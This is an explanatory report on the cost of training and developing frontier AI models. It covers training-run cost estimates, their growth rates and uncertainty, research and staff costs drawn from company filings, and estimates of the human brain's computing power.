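| Typical notable system | June 2009 | no figure | $0.02 | Epoch AI | Trend in chip prices, hardware only |
| Typical notable system when AlexNet appeared | Late 2012 | no figure | about $1 | Calculated from the same trend | Trend in chip prices, hardware only |
| GNMT (Google's translation network) | Sept 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | $200,000 | Epoch AI | Amortised hardware plus energy |
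| AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | 6.5 × 10^20 (doubtful) | $600,000 | Epoch AI | Amortised hardware plus energy |
| OpenAI Five | Dec 2019 | 6.7 × 10^22 | $4 million | Epoch AI | Amortised hardware plus energy |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | Epoch AI | Amortised hardware plus energy |
| GPT-3.5 | Nov 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | $5 million | Epoch AI | Amortised hardware plus energy |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | Epoch AI | Amortised hardware plus energy |
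| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | Epoch AI | Amortised hardware plus energy |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million | Epoch AI | Amortised hardware plus energy |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | no firm figure | roughly $200 million | Epoch AI | Rough comparison with Grok 4 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $490 million | Epoch AI | Chip rental, and amortised hardware plus energy |
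| Leading closed systems | 2026 | no public figure | no public figure | none | none |

The most important gap is in the last row. In September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, then more than a year old. To estimate a run's cost, an outsider needs the number of chips and how long they ran, or enough detail about the model to work out its training compute. Developers of closed systems often publish neither. There are gaps before 2026 too. For example, the cost list omits Grok 3, from February 2025, which was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP.

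### The early estimates

For the years up to 2022, Epoch AI divided each system's training compute by the computing that a dollar's worth of hardware does over its life:

cost = training compute ÷ (FLOP/s per dollar × share of rated speed × seconds before replacement)

Epoch assumed that chips ran at 35% of their rated speed and lasted two years. It took FLOP/s per dollar from a trend line based on the prices of 470 graphics chips, and this figure doubled about every two and a half years. The two cents for 2009 therefore covers a small share of a graphics card's working life, although the researchers still needed a whole card. The $1 for late 2012 is also a point on a trend line, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular that year, may have cost several times as much.

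Estimates from the same organisation for a single run can differ a lot. The 2023 report gives $700,000 for GPT-3 if the chips followed the average price trend, and $1.1 million at the price of the V100 chips OpenAI used. The later list gives $2 million, partly because it includes servers, networking and electricity.

The figures for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, are harder to interpret. The list shows it using about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's computing at almost a third of the cost. The 2023 report put its cost at $1.5 million, which at that report's prices implies about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as GPT-3. A likely explanation is that the cost includes the games the program played against itself, but the list's compute figure does not. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that these simulated games used most of the computing, and it excludes AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master from its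 compute trend because they distort it.

The AlphaGo programs also affected Epoch's 2023 conclusion that spending on the most expensive runs was growing more slowly than spending on notable systems in general. Across all 124 systems, cost grew by a factor of about 3.1 a year. Among the largest systems since 2015, it grew by a factor of only about 1.6 a year, with a 90% range of roughly 1.3 to 2.5, in part because the AlphaGo programs set such a high starting point. Six weeks after the report, OpenAI released GPT-4, which cost about twelve times as much as the most expensive system in the report. The cost estimates used different methods, so the real jump may have been smaller, but it was far above the slow trend.

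### How Cottier and colleagues priced 45 models

The standard estimate of growth since 2016 comes from Cottier and colleagues. They started with 796 notable models in Epoch's database and kept the 276 that had a training compute estimate and appeared between October 2015 and the end of 2023. From these they selected the 45 that were among the ten most compute-intensive models when they came out.

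The estimate for each model starts with the purchase price of its hardware. This is the chip's earliest price, multiplied by about 1.6 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. Nvidia's A100 chip sold for about $15,000 in 2020, so with its share of the server and network it cost about $31,000.

Cottier and colleagues then estimated how much of that value remained when training began. They divided the price by 1.38 for each year since the chip became available, because chips lose value as newer ones do more computing for the same money. After two years, the A100's value falls from $31,000 to about $16,000. They charged the training run about 32% of the remaining value per year, so a three-month run costs about 8% of it, or $1,300 per chip.

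A developer with 10,000 of these chips would therefore have paid more than $300 million for the hardware, but the amortised cost of the run would be only $13 million. Cottier and colleagues added the cost of electricity, which they calculated by multiplying the hardware's rated power by the share of that power it draws in practice (about 75% for graphics chips), the overhead for cooling and power distribution, the length of the run and the industrial price of electricity.

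By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train on hardware that cost $800 million to buy. Across the models studied, the purchase price was ten to a hundred times the amortised cost. The amortised cost is the right figure for judging whether a model earned back its training cost. But a developer that can't rent the chips needs the full purchase price before training starts, so that price is the better measure of who can afford to try. It grew 2.5 times a year, almost the same rate as the amortised cost.

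As a check, the researchers priced the runs again at cloud rental rates, multiplying chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) by the hourly price under a three-year commitment. The resulting costs were about twice as high on average, which makes sense because rental prices include the cloud company's profit. They rose by a factor of 2.6 a year, close to the main method's 2.4. But both methods use the same estimates of chip-hours, so their agreement is evidence only that the chip prices are reasonable.

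### How uncertain the figures are

The growth rate is much more certain than the cost of any one model. Cottier and colleagues give a 95% range of 2.0 to 3.1 around their growth rate of 2.4. The result changed little when they varied the rate at which chips lose value or used the top three, five or twenty models instead of the top ten. For a single model trained on graphics chips, the true cost could be 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which puts GPT-4 between $12 million and $160 million.

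Including models trained on TPUs, Google's own chips, did affect the growth estimate. Without them, it rises to 2.9 times a year, with a range of 2.3 to 3.8. Google didn't sell TPUs at the time, so the researchers had to estimate their cost. They used about $5,000 per chip, the midpoint between the manufacturing cost and the price of an equally fast graphics chip. TPUs also help explain why Gemini Ultra appears cheaper than GPT-4 despite using more than twice as much computation. Google avoids the chip seller's markup, and its chips had already lost about half their value before training began.

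The estimates could be checked against reported costs for only two models, and the main method's estimate was too low for both. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a model built to match GPT-3, records a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The main method gave $0.7 million and the cloud method $1.5 million. For BLOOM, which a large research collaboration built with public money, the grant and the final run's share of the project's energy use suggest a cost of about $1.2 million. The main method gave $0.8–0.9 million and the cloud method $2 million. Two models are too few to correct the whole series, but they suggest that the dollar figures in the table are more likely too low than too high. If the estimates are off by about the same proportion every year, the error doesn't affect the growth rate.

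Three texts of the work all give 2.4 times a year as the main growth rate, but they differ in other figures. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, the summary of the paper by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), gives a range of 2.0 to 3.1 at 95% confidence. The conclusion of a later text of the paper gives 2.0 to 2.9 at 90% confidence, a narrower range mainly because the confidence level is lower. The title of Cottier and Rahman's list gives a doubling time of eight months, which is equivalent to growth of 2.8 times a year and matches the estimate without TPUs. At 2.4 times a year, costs would double every nine and a half months.

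Grok 4 came out after the paper, and Epoch AI estimated its training cost separately. Epoch relied on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, to estimate that training took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $490 million. A second calculation, which added the purchased chips' loss in value to the cost of electricity, gave the same figure.

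Both calculations again depend on one estimate of chip-hours, which may be low. Epoch AI uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip when it converts FLOP into dollars. To do 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have had to average about 57% of that peak. BLOOM's chips ran at 48%, and Epoch assumed 35% in its 2023 report. At 40%, the same computing would have taken about 350 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million.

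### Why cost rose while computing got cheaper

By the time of Grok 4, a dollar bought about six times as much training compute as it had for GPT-3, so GPT-3's training compute would have cost about $300,000 instead of $2 million. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus computer could also finish GPT-3's two-week training run in under two hours. But developers kept buying more compute because bigger runs had reliably produced better models, and their purchases grew faster than prices fell.

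Epoch AI's dashboard, in its update of November 2026, gives the three rates involved:

- training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020;
- computing per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023;
- training cost has grown 3.5 times a year.

If compute grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, cost grows about 3.4 times a year (5 ÷ 1.49), close to the 3.5 that Epoch reports. The match is partly luck, because the compute and price rates cover different periods. The chip figure also covers all AI chips sold in a quarter, including those that run finished models and some that are not yet in use.

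The sales data behind the chip figure show the same pattern. Spending on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks rose sixteenfold, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars. Computing per dollar rose by a factor of two and a half, so buyers got about forty times as much computing.

Price-performance rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. It also depends on who is buying. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, because Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners rather than a market price. That price excludes the cost of designing the chip, and Epoch compares rated speeds, so Google's advantage on a real training run could be smaller.

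Splitting the growth in compute into more chips, longer training runs and faster chips also helps explain the rise in cost. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth among the ten largest models to the number of chips. On a logarithmic scale, 40% of a fivefold annual increase is a factor of 1.9 a year. Epoch AI also reports that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Together these account for a factor of about 2.7 a year, and faster chips would have to account for the remaining factor of 1.9.

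Doubling the number of chips or the length of a run roughly doubles the cost, but a faster chip adds to the cost only if its price is higher. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,699 in 2016 and its H100 about $30,000 in 2023, so the price grew by a factor of about 1.27 a year. Multiplying the growth in the number of chips, the length of runs and the price per chip (1.9 × 1.4 × 1.27) gives about 3.4 again. This is a rough calculation with figures from different years, but it suggests that most of the increase came from developers using more chips for longer, and less of it from higher chip prices.

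Developers will soon be unable to increase training compute by making runs longer. Epoch calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and on the current trend frontier systems will reach that length around 2027. After that, compute can keep growing at the same rate only if developers add chips faster or chips improve faster. Adding chips would raise what developers must spend before training begins, even if the amortised cost of a run followed its previous trend.

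The choice of starting date explains part of the difference between the dashboard's 3.5 and Cottier and colleagues' 2.4. Cost grew about 2.4-fold a year from GNMT in 2016 to Grok 4 in 2025, and about 2.9-fold a year from GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4. Compute grew about 3.6-fold and 4.2-fold a year over the same two periods. Clusters also grew more slowly over the longer period. Rahman counts 800 graphics chips for a Google model in 2016 and 16,384 for Llama 3.1 in 2024 in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, which is growth of about 1.5-fold a year. Some of the difference remains unexplained, but growth rates measured between two models are sensitive to the choice of models.

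### Why the rise is uneven

The record cost has risen in jumps, not smoothly as a growth rate of 2.4 or 3.5 might suggest. In December 2019, the highest cost on Epoch's list was $4 million, for OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Almost three years later, it was $5 million, for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then raised it to $40 million. Llama 3.1 added only $10 million over the next sixteen months, and a year after that Grok 4 cost ten times as much as Llama 3.1. GPT-4.5 was released between those two, but Epoch has only a rough estimate of its cost.

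Release dates make some of the jumps look more sudden than they were. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before the date the list gives for GPT-3.5. Even allowing for this, costs have gone long periods without a new record, so a year without one, such as the year after Grok 4, is weak evidence that they have stopped rising.

Developers sometimes choose a smaller training run. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, that would have cost about $1 billion. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 instead used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier.

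The reason was a change in how developers could best use computing. Training a language model has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and in post-training, developers improve how it answers questions and solves problems. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. Around September of that year, researchers found methods that let models reason through a problem at length, which made extra post-training far more valuable.

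Epoch illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the new methods could reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies from one test to another.

OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5 to get something better still. According to Epoch, it didn't because post-training at that scale would have needed more experiments and more high-quality data than it had time for, since its competitors were gaining ground, especially in coding. GPT-5 may not have been cheaper to develop overall, because OpenAI's spending on experiments, which the next section covers, was rising.

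Epoch expected the saving to be temporary. Because post-training was such a small part of the total, developers could increase it about tenfold every four months, but at that pace it would soon cost as much as pre-training. Further improvement would then require larger runs again, so Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. There is no public estimate yet against which to check this prediction.

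The most expensive system can also differ from the most capable one. Epoch estimates that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. If training compute had grown fivefold each year, it would have risen more than fiftyfold over that period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating the best models from other companies. The cost of the most expensive system therefore overstates what developers had to spend on a final training run to reach the best performance of the day.

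### Has a training run cost $1 billion yet?

Cottier and colleagues predicted that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, the cost would reach $1 billion in November 2026 if projected from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, or in about May 2026 if projected from Grok 4.

No published estimate had reached $1 billion by the summer of 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch's database month by month, and in July 2026 the record was still only about ten times the cost of GPT-4. The prediction has not yet come true on the public record, but a few months remain before 2027. A developer may have spent more than $1 billion on a run without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate the cost. Grok 4 may also have cost more than $1 billion, since the margin of error that Cottier and colleagues allow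 for graphics chips would put its cost between about $150 million and $2 billion.

Some in the industry expected training runs to reach the threshold sooner. Cottier and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within two years. The most expensive 2024 model on Epoch's list is Llama 3.1, at $50 million. Amodei may have been using a broader measure of cost. GPT-4 had already cost almost $1 billion before he spoke, if the purchase price of the hardware is included.

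Epoch's forecasts from early 2023 had mixed success. Its trend line for the largest systems projected a cost of $80 million for a training run at the start of 2030, with a range of $6 million to $700 million. Grok 4 cost six times the central figure more than four years before that date. The report also included a forecast based on judgment, which allowed for costs the estimates left out and for slower future growth. This forecast put the most expensive run at the start of 2025 at $380 million, with a range of $55 million to $1.5 billion. Epoch's rough figure for GPT-4.5 and its estimate for Grok 4 both fall well inside that range.

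In the same forecast, the cost of the most expensive run grows by a factor of only 1.6 a year from 2025 and reaches $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021, around 2040. That amount is about the limit that Cotra placed on spending. If the cost grew from Grok 4's $490 million by a factor of 2.4 a year, it would reach the limit in 2032, and by a factor of 3.5 a year, in 2030.

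## What does it cost to develop a frontier system once research and staff are counted?

The prices in the previous section cover only final training runs. A developer also pays for researchers, experiments, synthetic training data and models it never releases. Where there is enough data to add up these costs, the total is about three to eleven times the price of the final run.

### The full cost of four models

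Cottier and colleagues estimated the total development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. To estimate the computing cost, they multiplied the cost of the final training run by a factor that covers experiments, failed attempts, testing and later adjustments. Thin evidence from GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's general use of its AI computers suggested a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a midpoint of about 2.2.

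One estimate of staff costs multiplies the number of people credited on each model by the share of their time it took, their pay and the length of the project. GPT-4 had 284 credited contributors. If each spent a fifth of their time on it, that is equivalent to about 57 full-time people, who would cost roughly $19 million a year at the median pay of $330,000.

Across the four models, the costs divide as follows:

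| Part of development cost | Share, counting company shares given as pay | Share, leaving them out |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research staff | 29–49% | about 20–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Chips make up about half of the hardware cost, or roughly a quarter of the total. Paying staff in company shares uses no cash, so the right-hand column is the better guide to how much money a developer must raise. But a government project that couldn't offer shares would probably have to pay higher salaries.

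GPT-4's hardware cost was $90 million over the whole project, and the final training run cost $40 million including energy. If hardware made up 47–64% of the total, developing GPT-4 cost between $140 million and $190 million, so the final training run accounted for between a fifth and just over a quarter of the total.

The staff costs are the least certain of these estimates. Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much each contributor worked, and for most models they used a range of 5% to 80% of full time. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, at 49%, partly because its paper credits 941 people and partly because Google gets its own chips cheaply. The estimates also leave out the cost of acquiring training data, the data-centre buildings and the people who operate them, so the true totals are probably higher.

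### Final runs and research at three companies

More direct evidence on experiments became available in January 2026, when the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong. Their listing documents stated how much they had spent on computing for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those sums with the estimated cost of the final runs behind the companies' released models, and includes an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024.

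| Company | Period of spending | Research computing, including final runs | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from their own documents, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu converted each model's FLOP into chip-hours and priced them at rental rates. They assumed that chips ran at 15–35% of their rated speed for most training and rented for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP could then cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of these inputs to measure how much the uncertainty affected the ratios.

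Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time producing attempts. How much of the chips' rated speed it achieves is unclear, because Denain and Wu give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The lower range would make the final runs more expensive and the ratios higher.

They also had to match spending to models, because a company pays for research before it releases the resulting model. They allowed for a one-quarter delay and compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025.

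MiniMax's ratio depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose final run might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the ratio falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo. The full-year total of $141 million is also slightly doubtful, since Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone. The true total should therefore be higher, which would lower the ratio.

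Z.ai's ratio may be too high for a different reason. Its disclosed figure covers only computing services bought from other companies, but Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment. Including the research done on that equipment would raise the total.

Three companies are too few to establish a typical ratio, and only one was at the frontier. But they differ in size, country and business, and final runs took less than a quarter of spending on research computing at each. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because chips tend to sit idle more often during research, while staff fix errors or wait between experiments.

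If most of the money goes on finding out what works rather than on final runs, a company that can learn this from others should be able to build a similar model for much less. It would also use a larger share of its research computing for final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with the Claude models for distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Z.ai was also behind the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's, so Denain and Wu regard the evidence on catching up as inconclusive.

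### Adding the staff

Epoch AI's breakdown also makes it possible to compare research computing with pay:

| Spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Computing to serve customers | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | included below | $48 million | $72 million |
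| Everything else | $2.9 billion, with staff | $86 million | $48 million |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Anthropic column comes from press reports of its finances in December 2025, before the company published any accounts. The other two columns come from listing documents.

Staff made up about 25% of the combined cost of staff and research computing at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. These shares are a little below the 29–49% that Cottier and colleagues found, even though they include employees who do no research. At Anthropic, the share was at most 41%, since the $2.9 billion covers more than staff.

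Final runs are therefore an even smaller share of development cost than of research computing. They account for about 17% of development cost at MiniMax and 9% at Z.ai, so the full cost was about six and eleven times that of the final runs. These multiples are rough because the periods don't match exactly. For Grok 4, whose final runs cost an estimated $490 million, they would give a development cost of about $3 billion to $5.5 billion. Neither company is much like xAI, so the range mainly shows how much more a developer can need than the price of the final run.

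GPT-4's multiple was lower, between 3.5 and 5. One reason is that Cottier and colleagues tried to count only the work that led to a particular model, while a company's accounts also include basic research and abandoned projects. Research may also have become a larger part of the work since GPT-4, but the two methods differ too much to show whether it has.

Given these results, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars to develop a leading system seems low for a company that does its own research. It is closer to the cost of a final training run, or to the cost for a developer that already has the methods and staff.

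### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The widely quoted price of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, $5.576 million, leaves out much of the work of developing it. DeepSeek released the model in December 2024 with a technical report that put its training at 2.788 million chip-hours, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report stated that the figure covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. Many commentators still took it as the price of building a model that rivalled much more expensive American ones.

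DeepSeek has not published a figure for the excluded work. If its final run took the same share of research computing as final runs did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, that computing would have cost between $25 million and $58 million, not counting staff pay. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek may have been more frugal than those companies, and its research also served other models.

The $5.6 million is still a useful estimate of what the computing would cost someone who already had DeepSeek's methods, data and code and wanted to repeat the run. It can also be compared with other estimates for final runs, such as those in the previous section. But comparing it with a company's yearly budget does not show that the rest of the money was wasted.

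### What Anthropic's accounts show

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. It gave outsiders their first detailed look at the costs of a company whose main business is building frontier systems. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). This figure covers the chips, data centres and power used both to train models and to run them for customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

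The filing does not divide that sum between development and serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated the division from other lines in the accounts:

| Anthropic's computing | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filed |
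| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filed |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware |

The $5.93 billion is what remains after subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and free users. It is a minimum because Tom's Hardware treats the whole cost of revenue as computing and uses the highest plausible figure for free access. By this estimate, training, research and internal use took at least 66% of computing spending, up from about 50% a year earlier. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026) cites a similar figure from the Financial Times, which put the share spent on serving paying customers at about a quarter.

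Not all of the $5.93 billion went towards new models, since internal use includes Anthropic's own employees working with Claude. It is also becoming harder to separate the cost of using a model from the cost of developing the next one, because when an AI agent runs an experiment, the cost of running a finished model becomes part of the cost of developing another. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that, by the company's account, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. The cost to OpenAI is probably lower than that value.

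Anthropic's operating expenses for the half-year, the sum of its revenue and its operating loss, were about $17 billion. Computing made up 53% of them, and another $3.2 billion went on sales, marketing and fees to partners such as the cloud companies that resell Claude. That leaves around $5 billion for staff and everything else, so staff may have become a smaller share of the total. If even half of that $5 billion was pay, it would come to almost $1 million a year for each of the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September, about three times the median that Cottier and colleagues assumed.

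### How fast the spending has grown

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* traces Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on the prospectus and quoted by the blogger thezvi. The earlier press reports behind Epoch AI's breakdown imply $6.8 billion, which suggests they were reasonably accurate.

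These totals grew faster than the record cost of a final training run, which rose by an estimated 2.4 to 3.5 times a year. But the totals include the cost of serving customers, so research spending didn't necessarily grow faster than training spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026, which suggests rapid growth in both research and training.

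Spending can also rise faster than the amount of computing it buys. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5 billion on short-term capacity, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The company said short-term capacity cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Part of the latest increase therefore reflects a shortage of chips, and the same work could cost less if chip supply met demand.

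A company's total expenses are a worse guide to development cost than its spending on computing, because they include items unrelated to building a model. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts Anthropic's operating expenses at $34.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $18.8 billion was for compute and infrastructure. The rest includes a $2 billion third-quarter charge for a programme that matches employees' donations.

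Future accounts may be harder to compare with these. Anthropic has mostly rented its computing, and it records the rent as an expense as it uses the capacity. It is now starting to buy chips and install them in rented data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). A large purchase will use cash immediately, but amortisation will spread the expense over time.

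### OpenAI's reported accounts

OpenAI has published no comparable filing. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them in June 2026. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had total costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025.

The figures in that account don't separate research, computing and staff. About half of the costs, or about $17 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing and one of its investors. Some of that paid for serving customers, and some may not have been for computing at all, so the full amount shouldn't be counted as research computing. The best public estimate of OpenAI's spending on research computing is still Epoch AI's $5 billion for 2024.

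OpenAI seems to expect its spending on computing for research to keep growing. Investor.bg's *Какво се крие зад финансите на OpenAI и Anthropic преди предстоящите IPO-та* relays a Wall Street Journal report on confidential documents that OpenAI and Anthropic showed to investors. OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on computing for research in 2028, which would mean growth of about 2.2 times a year from $5 billion in 2024. The documents give profit both with and without training costs, and a spokesperson said that OpenAI could reduce its training spending. The research budget therefore depends partly on how fast OpenAI chooses to advance, and may be higher than the minimum cost of a new model.

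### Why there is no price for one model

Company accounts group expenses by purpose, such as serving customers, research and sales, rather than by model. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that resource. A developer could publish the chip-hours of its final training run, as DeepSeek did, but this would give competitors information about its methods, and the figure would still exclude research.

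Even with full access to the records, an accountant could not calculate a single correct cost for a model, because much of the research serves several models. An experiment on how to choose training data may improve every model a company releases for years. Models may also share the same pre-training, so Denain and Wu count it only once when a company releases both an original model and an adjusted version.

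OpenAI's 2024 figures show how much the method of division matters. Suppose that a company spends $5 billion on research computing, that its final runs cost $500 million in total, and that one of them cost $200 million, about as much as GPT-4.5's:

- Charging the model only for its own run gives $200 million, plus any experiments that the company would have skipped without it.
- Dividing all research in proportion to the cost of final runs gives the model 40% of the total, or $2 billion.
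- Charging the whole programme to the company's best model gives $5 billion.

The right estimate depends on its purpose. A company deciding whether to cancel a model should count the costs it would save, which exclude most of the shared research because that money is already spent. A competitor that can learn the research results from others also faces a cost closer to the $200 million, plus the cost of its own staff and mistakes.

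Dividing research spending in proportion to training compute is better for judging whether a whole series of models paid for itself, because it charges every dollar of research to some model. However, GPT-5 probably needed less training compute than GPT-4.5 and relied more on new methods, so this rule would charge it less for research even though it benefited more. Dividing by revenue would avoid that problem, but a model's cost would then depend on how well it sold, making the figure useless for judging whether the model was worth building.

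The total also depends on which period's spending is counted. If a company's research budget grows fourfold a year, moving the accounting period by one quarter changes the total by about 40%. Denain and Wu's one-quarter delay is reasonable for the last experiments before a release, but basic research may take years to become useful.

The claim that human-level AI is too expensive to develop is best judged against the cost of the whole programme up to the first success. The first builder has to pay for experiments that also help other models, and for those that fail, since it can't tell in advance which ones will. Anthropic spent about $26 billion on compute and infrastructure from the start of 2025 to September 2026, more than fifty times the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run. Some of that went towards serving customers, whose payments helped fund the rest. Unlike a project with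 nothing to sell until it reached human level, a company that sells each model along the way therefore never has to raise the full cost of the programme at once.

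## How much computing might human-level AI need, and at what price?

Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a human-level system, so any cost estimate depends on a guess. Some researchers start from the human brain and estimate how much computing it does, or how much evolution did to produce it. Others project how much more computing existing AI systems would need to match human performance. The guesses run from about 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP. At today's prices, the low end would cost about a million dollars and the high end far more than the world's total wealth.

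### How much computing does the brain do?

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the most thorough estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Whereas the 2008 roadmap priced a copy of a brain, Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

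Carlsmith's main method counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 connections, and each carries a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. If modelling a signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, modelling the whole brain takes about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found this range plausible, though he thought the reasons for a lower figure were stronger than the reasons for a higher one.

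The second method estimates the computing needed to match the whole brain by scaling up from a part that software can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gave this method less weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody is sure what the visual cortex is doing.

The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, matching the brain would take no more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The fourth method works from the speed at which information moves around the brain, but Carlsmith had not checked those estimates and discussed them only briefly.

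He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance the task requires more than 10^21. At *GATE*'s chip price, hardware for 10^15 FLOP/s costs $40,000 and hardware for 10^21 costs $40 billion.

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warned that the experts he found probably leaned towards low estimates. His own estimates, like the roadmap's dates for processing power, leave out limits on memory and data movement.

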